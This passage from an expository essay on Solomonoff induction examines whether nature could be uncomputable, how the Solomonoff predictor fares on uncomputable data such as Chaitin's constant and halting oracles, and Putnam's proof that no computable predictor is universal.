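- The Bekenstein bound, a result that came out of the physics of black holes, limits the entropy of any system with finite size and energy.
- Cosmologists estimate that the observable universe has finite entropy.

None of these establishes that the probabilities are computable. A coin toss has at most one bit of entropy, even if the coin's bias is an uncomputable number. Finite entropy limits how much information the outcomes carry, but a program may still be unable to calculate their probabilities. The argument from quantum states has the same gap. Two real numbers can describe a qubit, the simplest quantum system, but either could be uncomputable, which could make the probability of a measurement result uncomputable too. A quantum computer can simulate the system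 only if someone supplies these numbers to the necessary precision.

The finite size of the observable universe may make the assumption true, but only trivially. If the universe only ever produces a record of $N$ bits, some program contains the whole record and prints it. In the worst case that program is about $N$ bits long, and the theorem's bound on the total squared error is about $0.35N$. A forecaster who gives every bit a probability of one half has a squared error of 1/4 per bit, or $0.25N$ in total, so the theorem guarantees less than this forecaster achieves. The bound is informative only if a program much shorter than the data generates the data's probabilities, and Özkural's arguments from finiteness don't show that such a program exists.

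### A wave that solves the halting problem

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards proved that the three-dimensional wave equation can turn a computable starting state into an uncomputable one. According to Weihrauch's summary in *non-computable waves* (2000), the wave's amplitude is a computable function at time 0 but is continuous and not computable at time 1. Weihrauch asks whether one could use the theorem to build a "wave computer" that outperforms a Turing machine.

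A simplified construction shows how the computability disappears. Take a wave that starts at rest and is the same in every direction, so that its initial amplitude is a function $f(r)$ of the distance $r$ from the centre. If waves travel at speed 1, the amplitude at the centre at time $t$ is

$$u(0,t) = f(t) + t\,f'(t).$$

The value at the centre at time 1 therefore depends on the slope $f'(1)$ as well as the amplitude $f(1)$. We can build $f$ out of ripples around the distance $r = 1$, one for each program that halts. If program $n$ halts after $s$ steps, its ripple crosses zero at $r = 1$ with a slope of $2^{-n}$, but its height is only about $2^{-n-s}$.

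A program can calculate $f$ to any precision by running all the programs for long enough, since those that halt later add only a negligible height. But $f(1)$ is zero and $f'(1)$ is the sum of $2^{-n}$ over all the programs that halt. The $n$th binary digit of this sum is 1 if program $n$ halts and 0 if it doesn't. The amplitude at the centre at time 1 equals this sum, so it is uncomputable.

This is a theorem about an equation, and a laboratory could probably never exploit it. The philosopher Itamar Pitowsky, as reported by Copeland and Shagrir, objected that such a complicated starting state would hardly arise naturally and that physicists never measure more than a few decimal digits. To read digit $n$ in the construction above, the experimenter would have to control ripples with heights around $2^{-n-s}$, and no computable function of $n$ gives an upper bound on $s$ for the programs that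 halt.

Second, a real detector averages over a small region. Pour-El and Richards also proved that the solution remains computable if one measures errors by the wave's energy instead of by its amplitude at each point. In that sense, averages over small regions are computable, and only the values at exact points can be uncomputable.

Pitowsky did conclude from the result that physical processes don't necessarily preserve computability. Copeland and Shagrir add that the required starting state could occur in some other possible world where the wave equation holds. That would bear on the claim that any lawful world must be computable, but it gives no reason to expect uncomputable data in our world.

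### Infinite computation in an hour

General relativity allows spacetimes in which the whole endless lifetime of one traveller lies in the finite past of another. Pitowsky and István Németi proposed in the late 1980s to use this effect for computation. In the version that Copeland and Shagrir describe, an observer wants to know whether a given program halts. The observer writes down 0, for "never halts", and sends the program to a machine that has unlimited time. The machine runs the program and sends back a signal only if the program halts. If a signal arrives, the observer changes the 0 to a 1. After an hour of the observer's time, the answer is correct whether or not the program halts.

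Németi and his colleagues locate the device near a huge, slowly rotating black hole and say that it conflicts with no accepted scientific principle. John Earman and John Norton pointed out in 1993 that the signal would gain so much energy on its way that it might destroy the observer. Another objection is that an endless computation needs unlimited memory, and therefore perhaps unlimited matter and energy. Researchers have proposed solutions to both problems, but all of this remains controversial.

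Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, adds that a process should count as physical computation only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values they want, and argues that nobody has shown that the proposed counterexamples meet this condition. The condition is reasonable for the modest thesis, but the convergence theorem's assumption could fail because of a natural process that doesn't meet it. This could happen if the results of the process reached an observer as part of an endless stream of data, even if the observer could not choose which values to obtain.

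Einstein's equations provably have solutions of the required kind, but that doesn't mean a working device could exist in our universe. If one did, its answers for program 1, program 2 and so on would form an uncomputable sequence that the observer could record without infinitely precise measurements.

### Constants with uncomputable digits

The most ordinary way the assumption could fail is if a constant of nature is an uncomputable real number. Piccinini argues that if physical quantities vary continuously, most physical processes turn one uncomputable quantity into another, which no Turing machine can do because it can't accept such an input. Copeland and Shagrir reply that this refutes only a version of the bold thesis that demands exact values. On the standard definition of computability for real functions, a program has to return the output to any required precision when given a sufficiently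 precise input. Addition is computable in this sense even when the numbers are not.

The reply successfully defends the bold thesis but not the assumption behind the convergence theorem. If a radioactive atom has an uncomputable probability of decaying within an hour, the predictor isn't given the digits of that probability, and strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply.

Özkural argues that real-valued quantities can't hold unlimited information, because the Bekenstein bound rules out infinite memory and the uncertainty principle limits the precision of every measurement. This is a serious objection to a machine that would store an uncomputable number and read off its digits. But no physical object has to store the atom's decay probability, which shows up only as a frequency over many trials.

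The digits appear very slowly. With a probability near one half, the typical error in the observed frequency after a million trials is about 0.0005, and each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many trials. At every stage, a computable probability that agrees with the true one in its first few digits fits the data about as well. An uncomputable constant may therefore be the likeliest way for the assumption to be false, and it would also be the hardest to notice. (How much this would harm the predictor is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

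Other objections, such as Schervish's remark that nature need not share statisticians' limits, put the burden of proof on those who assume computability, without describing an uncomputable process. The logician Georg Kreisel wrote in 1967 that there was no evidence that even quantum theory always produces computable behaviour from computable descriptions. Roger Penrose went further and conjectured that some mathematical insight is uncomputable, which would make the brain a counterexample to the bold thesis, but few of his critics accept this. Copeland and Shagrir conclude that all three physical theses are open empirical hypotheses.

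### What a finite record can settle

No finite record can refute or confirm the computability assumption, although calling it an empirical hypothesis suggests that evidence could decide it. For any observed string, some program prints it and then prints zeros forever, but an uncomputable sequence can also begin with that string. Observations can count heavily against a particular computable measure, such as the fair coin, but other computable measures will always fit them. This is one reason why the view that we will only ever encounter computably generated sequences is, as Sterkenburg says, "hard to evaluate".

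Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, examined a methodological argument for assuming that the environment is computable, and found that it depends on how many outcomes an observation can have. According to the argument, science tests theories by deriving predictions and comparing them with data. If no program can derive a theory's predictions, the theory seems untestable, and we would lose nothing by leaving it out.

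Suppose a theory predicts every observation with certainty, and a program reads the data as they arrive. The program can refute the theory, in the sense used here, if for all possible data it eventually rejects the theory when it is false and never rejects it when it is true. When each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, as with bits, any theory that a program can refute in this sense must have computable predictions.

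The proof turns the testing program into a predictor. The predictor finds the theory's first bit by running the testing program on all strings of length 1, then all strings of length 2, and so on, crossing out every string on which the program rejects the theory. If some strings beginning with the wrong bit remained at every length, then, because each string can be extended by one bit in only two ways, there would be an infinite sequence beginning with that bit on which the program never rejects the theory, even though the theory is false there. This contradicts the assumption that the program always rejects a false theory. So at some length every string with the wrong first bit has been crossed out, and the remaining strings all begin with the predicted bit. The same method finds every later bit.

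The argument fails when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. For this case, Kelly and Schulte construct a theory that a program can refute, although no program can derive its predictions. No formula of arithmetic can even define those predictions. Each observation in their example is a pair of numbers. The first is a term of the uncomputable sequence, and the second is a certificate that helps a program check the sequence. The theory predicts both numbers. The testing program reads the certificates from the data, so it never has to compute them.

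Some checks involve entries that haven't arrived yet, so the program has to wait for them, and the data may contradict the theory before the program can detect it. The example needs infinitely many outcomes because certificates can be arbitrarily large. If a certificate were written in bits, it might go on forever, and a program waiting for it to end would never reject the theory.

The delay is a problem for Bayesians, because someone who updates by conditioning must give a theory probability zero as soon as the data contradict it. Kelly and Schulte prove that, for their theory, no Bayesian whose probabilities can be defined by a formula of arithmetic will reach the truth on every possible data stream. The result covers Solomonoff's method too, because its probabilities are limit-computable and all limit-computable probabilities can be defined this way. A simple program does succeed on every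 stream. In a note, Kelly and Schulte add that each Bayesian still succeeds on a set of streams to which their own prior gives probability 1, and they leave readers to decide whether that is enough.

They also concede that the example is contrived and ask whether any scientifically interesting theory behaves like it. The example still refutes the general claim that a theory must have computable predictions before a computer can test it. The methodological defence is stronger for data in bits, but only against theories that predict every bit with certainty. It doesn't cover the case of an atom with an uncomputable decay probability, because no finite record strictly contradicts a theory that gives every outcome a nonzero probability.

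### Starting from induction instead of physics

Physicists normally assume an external world with laws and derive from it the probabilities of what an observer will see. Müller instead starts with those probabilities, assumes they are the ones Solomonoff induction assigns, and tries to derive from them the appearance of an external world with simple laws.

Müller's theory has two postulates. The first represents an observer's state at any moment, including everything they see and remember, as a finite string of bits, and a life as a sequence of such strings. The second gives the chance of each possible next state as its conditional algorithmic probability, a normalised version of the Solomonoff prior extended from single bits to whole states. The postulates allow strange transitions. In one of his examples, a bat flying through a cave could suddenly see a huge gold rock appear in front of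 it, but this is very improbable because it doesn't continue any simple pattern in the bat's past.

The mixture form of the prior suggests why laws should appear. Drawing data from a mixture is equivalent to choosing one hypothesis at random according to its weight and then generating the data from it, though Müller's normalisation makes this only approximately true of his theory. A hypothesis with a program 100 bits shorter than another's has about $2^{100}$ times the weight, so short programs are by far the most likely individual sources, and an observer whose data come from one of them will see simple statistical regularities. Müller reports that a longer companion paper proves that something very much like an objective external world emerges from the postulates.

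He also sees a practical use for the theory where physics gives no clear probabilities. Some cosmological models, for example, contain vast numbers of "Boltzmann brains", short-lived random fluctuations with the same memories as an ordinary observer. It is unclear what probability an observer in such a universe should assign to being one. Another of his examples is a dying person who wonders whether to expect the experiences of a computer simulation of their brain. Solomonoff induction assigns a probability in both cases, at least in principle.

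If the theory is right, it explains why physics has simple, computable laws, which other approaches assume. But it can't serve as independent evidence that the world is computable, because its second postulate already defines the observer's chances in terms of what ordinary programs can generate. If the postulate instead used machines that could solve the halting problem, it would give weight to laws that no ordinary program can calculate. Müller chooses ordinary programs because he considers algorithmic probability a uniquely natural mathematical structure. Ordinary experiments can't test this choice against conventional physics because, by his argument, his theory and conventional physics agree after enough observations wherever physics gives a definite probability.

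## How the predictor behaves in an uncomputable environment

The convergence theorem doesn't apply when no program can calculate the probabilities of the data, but the regret bound still does, because it holds for every string. So if some computable predictor predicts uncomputable data well, the Solomonoff predictor does nearly as well. How well any computable predictor can do depends heavily on the kind of uncomputable data.

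### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands on 1 with probability $\theta$, and no program can calculate the digits of $\theta$. Laplace's rule, $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ tosses, is computable and doesn't need to know $\theta$. Multiplying its predictions along any string of $n$ bits with $k$ ones gives the string a probability of

$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}}.$$

For 1110 this is 1/20. The coin gives the string probability $\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}$, so the regret of Laplace's rule against the true bias is

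$$\log_2\Big[(n+1)\binom{n}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\Big].$$

Apart from the factor $n+1$, the expression in brackets is the probability that the coin lands on 1 exactly $k$ times in $n$ tosses. No value of $k$ has a probability much above $1/\sqrt{2\pi n\theta(1-\theta)}$. The regret is therefore at most about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, plus a small constant that depends on $\theta$. For a million tosses, this is about 10 bits.

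The Solomonoff predictor loses at most a fixed amount more than Laplace's rule. If that amount is 100 bits, its regret against someone who knows $\theta$ is at most about 110 bits over a million tosses. The same steps as in the proof of the convergence theorem then show that the expected number of errors of 0.1 or more is at most about 3,800, compared with about 3,500 for a computable source with a complexity of 100 bits. Unlike the limit for a computable source, this one keeps growing, because the regret bound rises by half a bit every time the number of tosses doubles.

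The predictions also converge to $\theta$ for almost every $\theta$. Laplace's rule is the correct Bayesian forecast if the bias is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the coin is then tossed. This process defines a computable measure, so the convergence theorem applies to it. With probability 1, the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts approach those of Laplace's rule, which approach $\theta$. The exceptional biases, if there are any, have a total probability of zero under the uniform draw, but we can't conclude from this that a particular uncomputable $\theta$ isn't one of them.

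### A box that answers halting questions

Suppose a box prints whether program 1 halts, then whether program 2 halts, and so on. The sequence involves no randomness, but no program can produce all of it. Its first $n$ answers still have a very short description, which consists of $n$ and the number $k$ of the first $n$ programs that halt. For example, if three of the first eight programs halt, one can run all eight in parallel until three have halted and conclude that the other five never will.

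Each of the two numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the description takes roughly $2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a fixed amount for the procedure and a little to mark where the numbers end. (Rounding $n$ up to a power of two nearly halves this, because a power of two takes few bits to describe.) A string with a short program has a high prior probability, so the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on the first million answers is at most about 40 bits plus a constant. A predictor that assigned probability 1/2 to each answer would lose a million bits.

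The loss still grows without limit, however. If it stayed below 100 bits forever, every initial run of answers would have a prior probability above $2^{-100}$. Fewer than $2^{100}$ strings of any given length can have a probability that high. A program could list these strings as it found them and, with a finite amount of extra information, pick out the true answers at every length. The answers would then be computable, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

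In *is induction unformalizable?*, Wei Dai (2005) told a story about such a box. Aliens announce that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell sealed boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud reasons with a universal prior based on Turing machines. It gives halting boxes zero probability, attributes the sample's correct answers to chance, and forbids the sale. Dai concludes that the prior doesn't fully capture induction, since people would eventually believe the aliens.

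The calculation above contradicts the claim about pure chance. The probability that a fair coin gives 1,000 correct answers is $2^{-1000}$. The program that uses the count gives the same answers a prior probability of about $2^{-20}$, reduced by a constant factor. Even if that factor is $2^{-200}$, the posterior weight of pure chance is below $2^{-780}$. The predictor puts its weight on programs that get every answer right up to some large number, so it predicts that most of the next answers will also be right.

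The scientists in the story choose their own questions, which makes the bound weaker. If they pick programs at random from those of up to 1,000 bits, every answer can be worked out from the number of those programs that halt, which takes about 1,000 bits to write down. The questions and answers then come from a computable measure, and the convergence theorem limits the expected total squared error to about 350, plus a constant. At one question an hour, asking 1,000 questions would take six weeks. The theorem guarantees very little over a short test of long and difficult programs.

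Dai is right that the predictor never accepts the aliens' full claim. Because its loss on the fixed list grows without limit, its prior probability that the box answers every question correctly is zero, and no finite number of correct answers can raise it. Laplace's rule likewise gives zero probability to the claim that all ravens are black, however many black ravens have been observed.

### Digits that no program can compress

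The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a number that packs the same information much more tightly. Chaitin's constant, $\Omega$, is the probability that a universal machine halts when its program consists of coin flips:

$$\Omega = \sum_{p\ \text{halts}} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where the machine accepts only programs that mark their own end.

The first $n$ binary digits of $\Omega$ determine which programs of up to $n$ bits halt. We can identify them by running all programs in parallel and adding $2^{-\ell(p)}$ each time a program $p$ halts, until the total reaches the number that those $n$ digits represent. A program of up to $n$ bits that hasn't halted by then never will, because it would add at least $2^{-n}$ and push the total above $\Omega$. Twenty digits are therefore enough to determine which programs of up to 20 bits halt, while the halting box would need to print up to about two million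 answers.

No program much shorter than $n$ bits can print the first $n$ digits. If one could, a small addition would let it find the outputs of all halting programs of up to $n$ bits and print a string that is not among them. That string would have a complexity greater than $n$, but the extended program that printed it would be shorter than $n$ bits, which is a contradiction.

This makes $\Omega$ random in a precise sense. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, use Levin's criterion, under which a sequence is random relative to a computable measure $\mu$ if, for some constant $c$, every initial string $x$ satisfies $M(x)\le c\,\mu(x)$. The digits of $\Omega$ satisfy this with the fair coin as $\mu$. The predictor's loss on the first $n$ digits is therefore at least $n-\log_2 c$ bits, so in the long run it does no better than coin tossing.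 By dominance, the same is true of every computable predictor.

The table gives the predictor's extra loss over a million bits compared with someone who knows the source, leaving out constants.

| Data | Extra loss |
|---|---|
| Tosses of a coin with an uncomputable bias | about 10 bits |
| Halting answers in a fixed order | about 40 bits |
| Digits of Chaitin's constant | about 1,000,000 bits |

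### Whether a person could do better

Someone who recognises the digits of $\Omega$ has a hypothesis that the mixture lacks. Dai (2009) returned to this problem on a mailing list, in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied with the optimality reading, in which Solomonoff's method is meant to do at least as well as any computable probability distribution, not to assume that the universe is computable. He argued that people reason about uncomputable systems by a computable procedure, so the mixture already includes their reasoning. Dai agreed that a computable human couldn't beat the predictor in a prediction game.

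The person who recognises $\Omega$ still can't calculate its next digit, so they have no advantage in predicting it. They might use the digits already printed to work out which programs halt, and from that predict which conjectures mathematicians will later prove. But the mixture contains a program that applies the same method to the digits in the data, so the predictor will learn to use the device about as well as the person does.

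Like every regret guarantee, this defence is only relative. It also assumes that people are computable, and part of the evidence for that is physics that a working halting box would overturn. Dai asked what would happen if a person used uncomputable physics to extend their thinking. The predictor could use the device's outputs if they appeared in the data, but if they stayed inside the person's head, the regret bound would no longer cover that person's predictions.

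The defence also leaves out that people want induction to produce beliefs about the world, as well as predictions. A person can believe that a device prints $\Omega$, or that the world is uncomputable, but the predictor only has weights on programs, and a program that uses the digits well need not represent where they came from.

### Learning that two streams agree

Suppose the aliens provide a sheet with 1,000 digits of $\Omega$, and mathematicians verify them one at a time over many years. After enough matches, a person would expect the next verified digit to match the sheet. The Solomonoff predictor can also learn to expect a match, instead of giving each verified digit a probability of one half, even though the digits are random. By the time of the verification, the sheet is part of the data, and a program can predict each verified digit by copying it from the sheet.

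Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane studied the general problem in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). In their main example, every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00, and the odd-numbered bits can be anything.

The regret bound doesn't establish whether the predictor learns that each even bit copies the odd bit before it. A computable predictor can assign each odd bit a probability of one half and then predict the copy with certainty, which loses one bit per pair. The Solomonoff predictor's total loss exceeds this by at most a constant. If the odd bits have some structure, it may lose less than one bit on each of them, and it can then lose the difference on the copies and still satisfy the bound.

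Lattimore and colleagues proved that the prediction can fail because of the probability that the Solomonoff prior assigns to programs that print nothing more (discussed in a later section). They build a string after which this share is very large, using estimates of $M$ that rise from below. They choose a number $m$ and start with the empty string. Whenever the estimate for one continuation exceeds $2^{-m}$, they extend the string with the opposite bit. Each extension excludes at least $2^{-m}$ of the probability, so the process has to stop. Neither continuation of the finished string has a probability above $2^{-m}$.

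The string itself is much more probable, because the procedure needs only $m$, which takes at most about $2\log_2 m$ bits. For $m=50$, the two continuations together have a probability of at most $2^{-49}$, while the string's is about 1/2,500, up to constant factors. Lattimore and colleagues join a series of such strings end to end and repeat every bit. On the resulting sequence, the predictor's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1, though it always stays above some positive constant.

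Normalisation reverses the result. It divides the probability of each continuation by the sum of both:

$$M_{\text{norm}}(b\mid x)=\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}.$$

Suppose a computable rule either predicts the next bit or abstains for each string. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on some sequence and all of them are correct, the normalised probability of the bit it predicts converges to 1. The theorem holds whatever the other bits are. The two boxes that print $\Omega$ satisfy its condition, as do the sheet and its verification.

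The proof relies on a machine that can monitor a program's output and cut it off at the first bit that breaks the rule. This turns every program that breaks the rule into one that marks its own end. As strings get longer, such programs contribute a share of $M$ that tends to zero. Lattimore and colleagues took this fact from an unpublished result by other mathematicians. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) report that they found no public version of a proof of that result, but their own theorem establishes the convergence differently.

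They also show that if a program of $k$ bits decides which strings fit the pattern, the sum of the squared errors is at most $k^4 2^{2k}$, up to a constant factor. For $k=100$ this is about $10^{68}$, so learning could be too slow for the guarantee to be useful on any data set that people could collect. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows without limit, though very slowly. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound can be improved in general.

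They do improve it for classification, where the data consist of inputs followed by labels. In one of their examples, the rule for telling black-and-white films from colour ones is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films might be enormously complex. If a program of $k$ bits computes the labels within a fixed computable time limit, the bound is about $k^3(\log k)^4$. This is about two billion for $k=100$, again up to a constant factor.

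The positive theorem requires a rule that eventually either predicts or abstains on every string. A rule that waits for a program to halt before it predicts "halts" doesn't qualify, because it may wait forever. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for such rules. They left open whether it extends to noisy patterns, such as a second box that matches the first in nine cases out of ten. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) apply both results to a variant of AIXI in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and they think the extension to noisy patterns is unlikely.

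The original convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the predictor converges when the first stream is a particular random sequence such as $\Omega$. The theorem does apply to "toss a fair coin, then copy the result", which is a computable measure, but it guarantees convergence only with probability 1, and $\Omega$ is a single sequence with probability zero. Hutter and Muchnik asked whether the predictor converges on every individual sequence that is random by Levin's criterion. They proved that, for at least some universal semimeasures, it fails to converge on some of these sequences. Universal semimeasures are the lower semicomputable semimeasures with the same dominance property as $M$.

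The construction starts with a particular sequence that is random relative to the fair coin. If a universal semimeasure's predictions converge to one half on that sequence, it is mixed in equal parts with a second semimeasure built for the purpose. The mixture is still universal, because it gives every string at least half of what the original gave it, but its predictions miss one half by a fixed margin on a share of the steps that doesn't shrink to zero. Its total loss after n steps still stays within a constant of n bits, because the steps where it loses less than one bit offset the steps where it loses more.

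Hutter and Muchnik don't know whether every universal semimeasure fails in this way. They found a lower semicomputable mixture that converges on all random sequences, but it is not universal.

### Good probabilities and bad bets

Dai also argued that good probabilities don't guarantee good decisions. He imagined a being with a hypercomputer, a device that can solve problems no Turing machine can. The being simulates the Solomonoff predictor and always produces the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. If the predictor has to guess each bit, it is wrong every time, while the rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often.

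Yudkowsky replied that we should score the predictor's probabilities, not its guesses. He expected those probabilities to approach one half, so that the predictor's total log loss would exceed a fair coin's by only a finite amount. The regret bound confirms this. The predictor gives each actual bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least one bit per step, while the coin loses exactly one. The total excess is at most a constant, so the probabilities must approach one half. The predictor still guesses wrong forever, but by ever smaller margins. The earlier bound on losses from decisions doesn't help here, because it assumed a computable source.

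Yudkowsky asked for an example without a superintelligent adversary, and Dai offered one that uses the busy beaver function. $BB(n)$ is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with $n$ states takes. It grows faster than any computable function. The data consist of $BB(1)$ ones, a zero, $BB(2)$ ones, a zero, $BB(4)$ ones, and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 always pays $2^{-100}$, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is a zero and nothing otherwise.

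A person who understands how quickly the gaps grow will always bet on 1 after the first few rounds. The Solomonoff predictor gives a relatively high probability to a zero at positions with short descriptions, such as the one after exactly 1,000,000 ones. Whenever this probability exceeds $2^{-100}$, the predictor bets on 0. Dai argues informally that it will lose infinitely many of these bets, and that after the early rounds it will miss the real zeros because their positions are too complex. The total loss grows without limit, even though each loss is tiny.

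The person in this example only needs to prove that betting on 1 is the better policy, which doesn't require calculating the probability of a zero. The regret bound covers only predictors that produce computable probabilities, so it doesn't cover a computable decision-maker who reasons this way.

### Stronger machines and stronger priors

One could try to repair the prior in the alien story by giving the programs in the mixture access to a halting oracle, so that the mixture would include the aliens' box. But Dai pointed out in 2005 that machines with this oracle would have a halting problem of their own, and the new prior would give zero probability to a box that solved it. The same problem arises for any machine used to define the prior.

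Dai had earlier suggested measuring complexity by the length of a description in the language of set theory, rather than the length of a program for a machine. Each description of $l$ symbols from an alphabet of $n$ would contribute $n^{-l}$ to the weight of the object it describes. This weighting would give positive weight to halting boxes at every finite level. But he realised that it would give zero weight to a device that could decide the truth of every statement in set theory. Alfred Tarski had proved that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own statements, so the device would have no description in that language.

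*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* repeats the argument for a prior based on second-order logic, which allows statements about all properties as well as all objects. In the discussion, one commenter objected that a device that judges such statements is impossible, because one could ask it whether the universe implies that it will answer "no" to that question. The reply was that the device only has to judge statements in the logic, which need not describe the universe that contains it.

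Another commenter asked what such a prior would do with the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute. The answer was that the description should add weight to whichever number is correct, even though no known method can determine which one is. This shows a drawback of the stronger prior, which no procedure can approximate from below. Anyone with enough time can approximate the Solomonoff prior that way.

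Dai's 2009 version starts from Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number not definable in under eleven words". For any probability distribution $P$ over whole numbers, let $x$ be the smallest number with $P(x)<1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3)$. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers, and $3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow 3$ is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. The definition of $x$ is short, so a prior that favours short descriptions should give $x$ a reasonable probability. Because $P$ doesn't do this, it can't be universal.

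Abram Demski, another member of the list, doubted that description length should be the only factor and asked whether the argument could do without it. Dai answered with a version based on dominance. For each $n$, let $x_n$ be the smallest number with $P(x_n)<1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n)$. A new distribution gives $x_n$ probability $3^{-n}$ and otherwise follows $P$, suitably rescaled. Since $3^{-n}$ shrinks far more slowly than $1/(3\uparrow\uparrow\uparrow n)$, no fixed fraction of the new distribution stays below $P$. So every definable distribution fails to dominate some other distribution that is definable at most one level higher in Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

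The mathematics is hard to dispute, and Putnam's proof in the next section works in a similar way. People can still dispute whether a prior should dominate every distribution that someone could define. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* objected that the phrase defining $x$ isn't a description, since no one can use it to compute $x$. The response was that nobody can be sure physics rules out a device that would find $x$ and show it to us. Yudkowsky's reply that a computable reasoner can define the rival distribution but can't calculate its probabilities also applies.

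Demski noted that other uncomputable distributions dominate the Solomonoff prior, so this reply doesn't single it out. One candidate was a distribution proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber. Unlike Solomonoff's, it isn't limit-computable, which could be a reason to stop at Solomonoff's. But Demski suggested that a program might still approximate part of it by searching for proofs.

### Mixtures over larger classes

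One could also enlarge the class of hypotheses without requiring it to be universal. Whether a mixture then works depends on whether the class contains the true source. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) shows that if it does, some Bayesian mixture always achieves the best possible worst-case average loss in the long run, even when the class is uncountable.

If the true source can lie outside the class, every Bayesian mixture over the class can do much worse than another predictor. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) describes a class for which one predictor's average regret per step goes to zero, while the regret of every Bayesian mixture over the class grows in proportion to the length of the data. Such a class must be uncountable. No prior can give positive weight to each of uncountably many measures, so the dominance argument fails. Solomonoff's class is countable,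 so this failure can't affect Solomonoff induction's guarantee against computable predictors.

For some uncountable classes of processes, a single predictor has vanishing average regret against every member, whatever generates the data. *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) considers one such class, the processes with finite memory, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a limited number of recent symbols. The coin with an uncomputable bias is the simplest example. A computable mixture of counting rules achieves vanishing average regret against this class, so the Solomonoff predictor does too, even when the probabilities of the process are uncomputable.

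Ryabko also proves that no predictor can do the same for the class of all stationary processes, whose statistical properties do not change over time. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) therefore recommends choosing a class large enough to contain the true source, even if the lowest achievable average loss is then above zero. Dai's argument limits how far anyone can follow this advice, since no definable prior can dominate every definable source.

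## Why no computable predictor can be universal

The Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable, as any universal predictor must be. The proof comes from Putnam's criticism of Carnap, which appeared a year before Solomonoff's paper. Putnam set two conditions for an inductive method. The method must eventually detect every computable pattern (the learning condition), and a program must be able to calculate its predictions (the computability condition). Putnam thought that scientists' existing methods could meet the learning condition, and that Carnap's theory had to match them. He proved that no probability measure satisfies both conditions.

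Putnam also gave the argument in a talk for Radio Free Europe, where he treated a system of inductive logic as the design for a learning machine. As Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam concluded that a "cleverest possible" learning machine cannot exist, while Solomonoff was independently trying to describe one.

### A sequence built against the predictor

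Any computable predictor can be used to construct an infinite sequence of bits. The first bit is 0 if the predictor assigns a probability greater than 1/2 to a 1, and 1 otherwise. The same rule determines each later bit, using the probability the predictor assigns to a 1 after seeing all the earlier bits.

The predictor gives every bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so it loses at least one bit per step and never learns the pattern. But the sequence is computable, because the instructions above are a program that generates it, using the predictor's own program as a subroutine. Another computable predictor could run that program and get every bit right.

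(A program can calculate a probability only to some finite precision, so it can't always tell whether the probability is exactly 1/2. It doesn't need to. If it calculates each probability to within 0.01 and picks the bit that looks less likely, the predictor still gives that bit at most 0.51 and loses at least 0.97 bits.)

Laplace's rule, which assigns probability $(n+1)/(t+2)$ to the next bit being 1 after $n$ ones in $t$ bits, is easy to defeat in this way.

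| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit written next | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 1.322 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 1.222 |

The result is 101010…, on which Laplace's rule has a total loss of about 1,000,010 bits over the first million steps. A rule that always predicts the opposite of the last bit has no loss after the first step.

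One could add the alternating rule to the forecaster's list and mix it with Laplace's rule in equal parts. The mixture learns 101010… easily, but it is computable, so the construction works against it too. The sequence now begins 11, which gives the alternating rule a weight of zero, and continues 00101010…. It alternates forever from the fourth bit on, but the rule that would have predicted this no longer has any weight in the mixture. A less rigid version of the alternating rule would keep some weight after the first two bits, but some other computable sequence would defeat the new mixture.

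Leike and Hutter use the same construction to show that the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. If a program could compute the prior, it could also compute the predictions, and the construction would yield a computable sequence whose first $t$ bits have prior probability at most $2^{-t}$. But one of the prior's hypotheses gives this sequence probability 1, so dominance requires the prior probability to stay above some positive constant, which $2^{-t}$ falls below for large enough $t$. The argument applies to any measure that dominates all the computable ones, including the mixture over computable measures in Solomonoff's 1964 paper.

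### Which condition to give up

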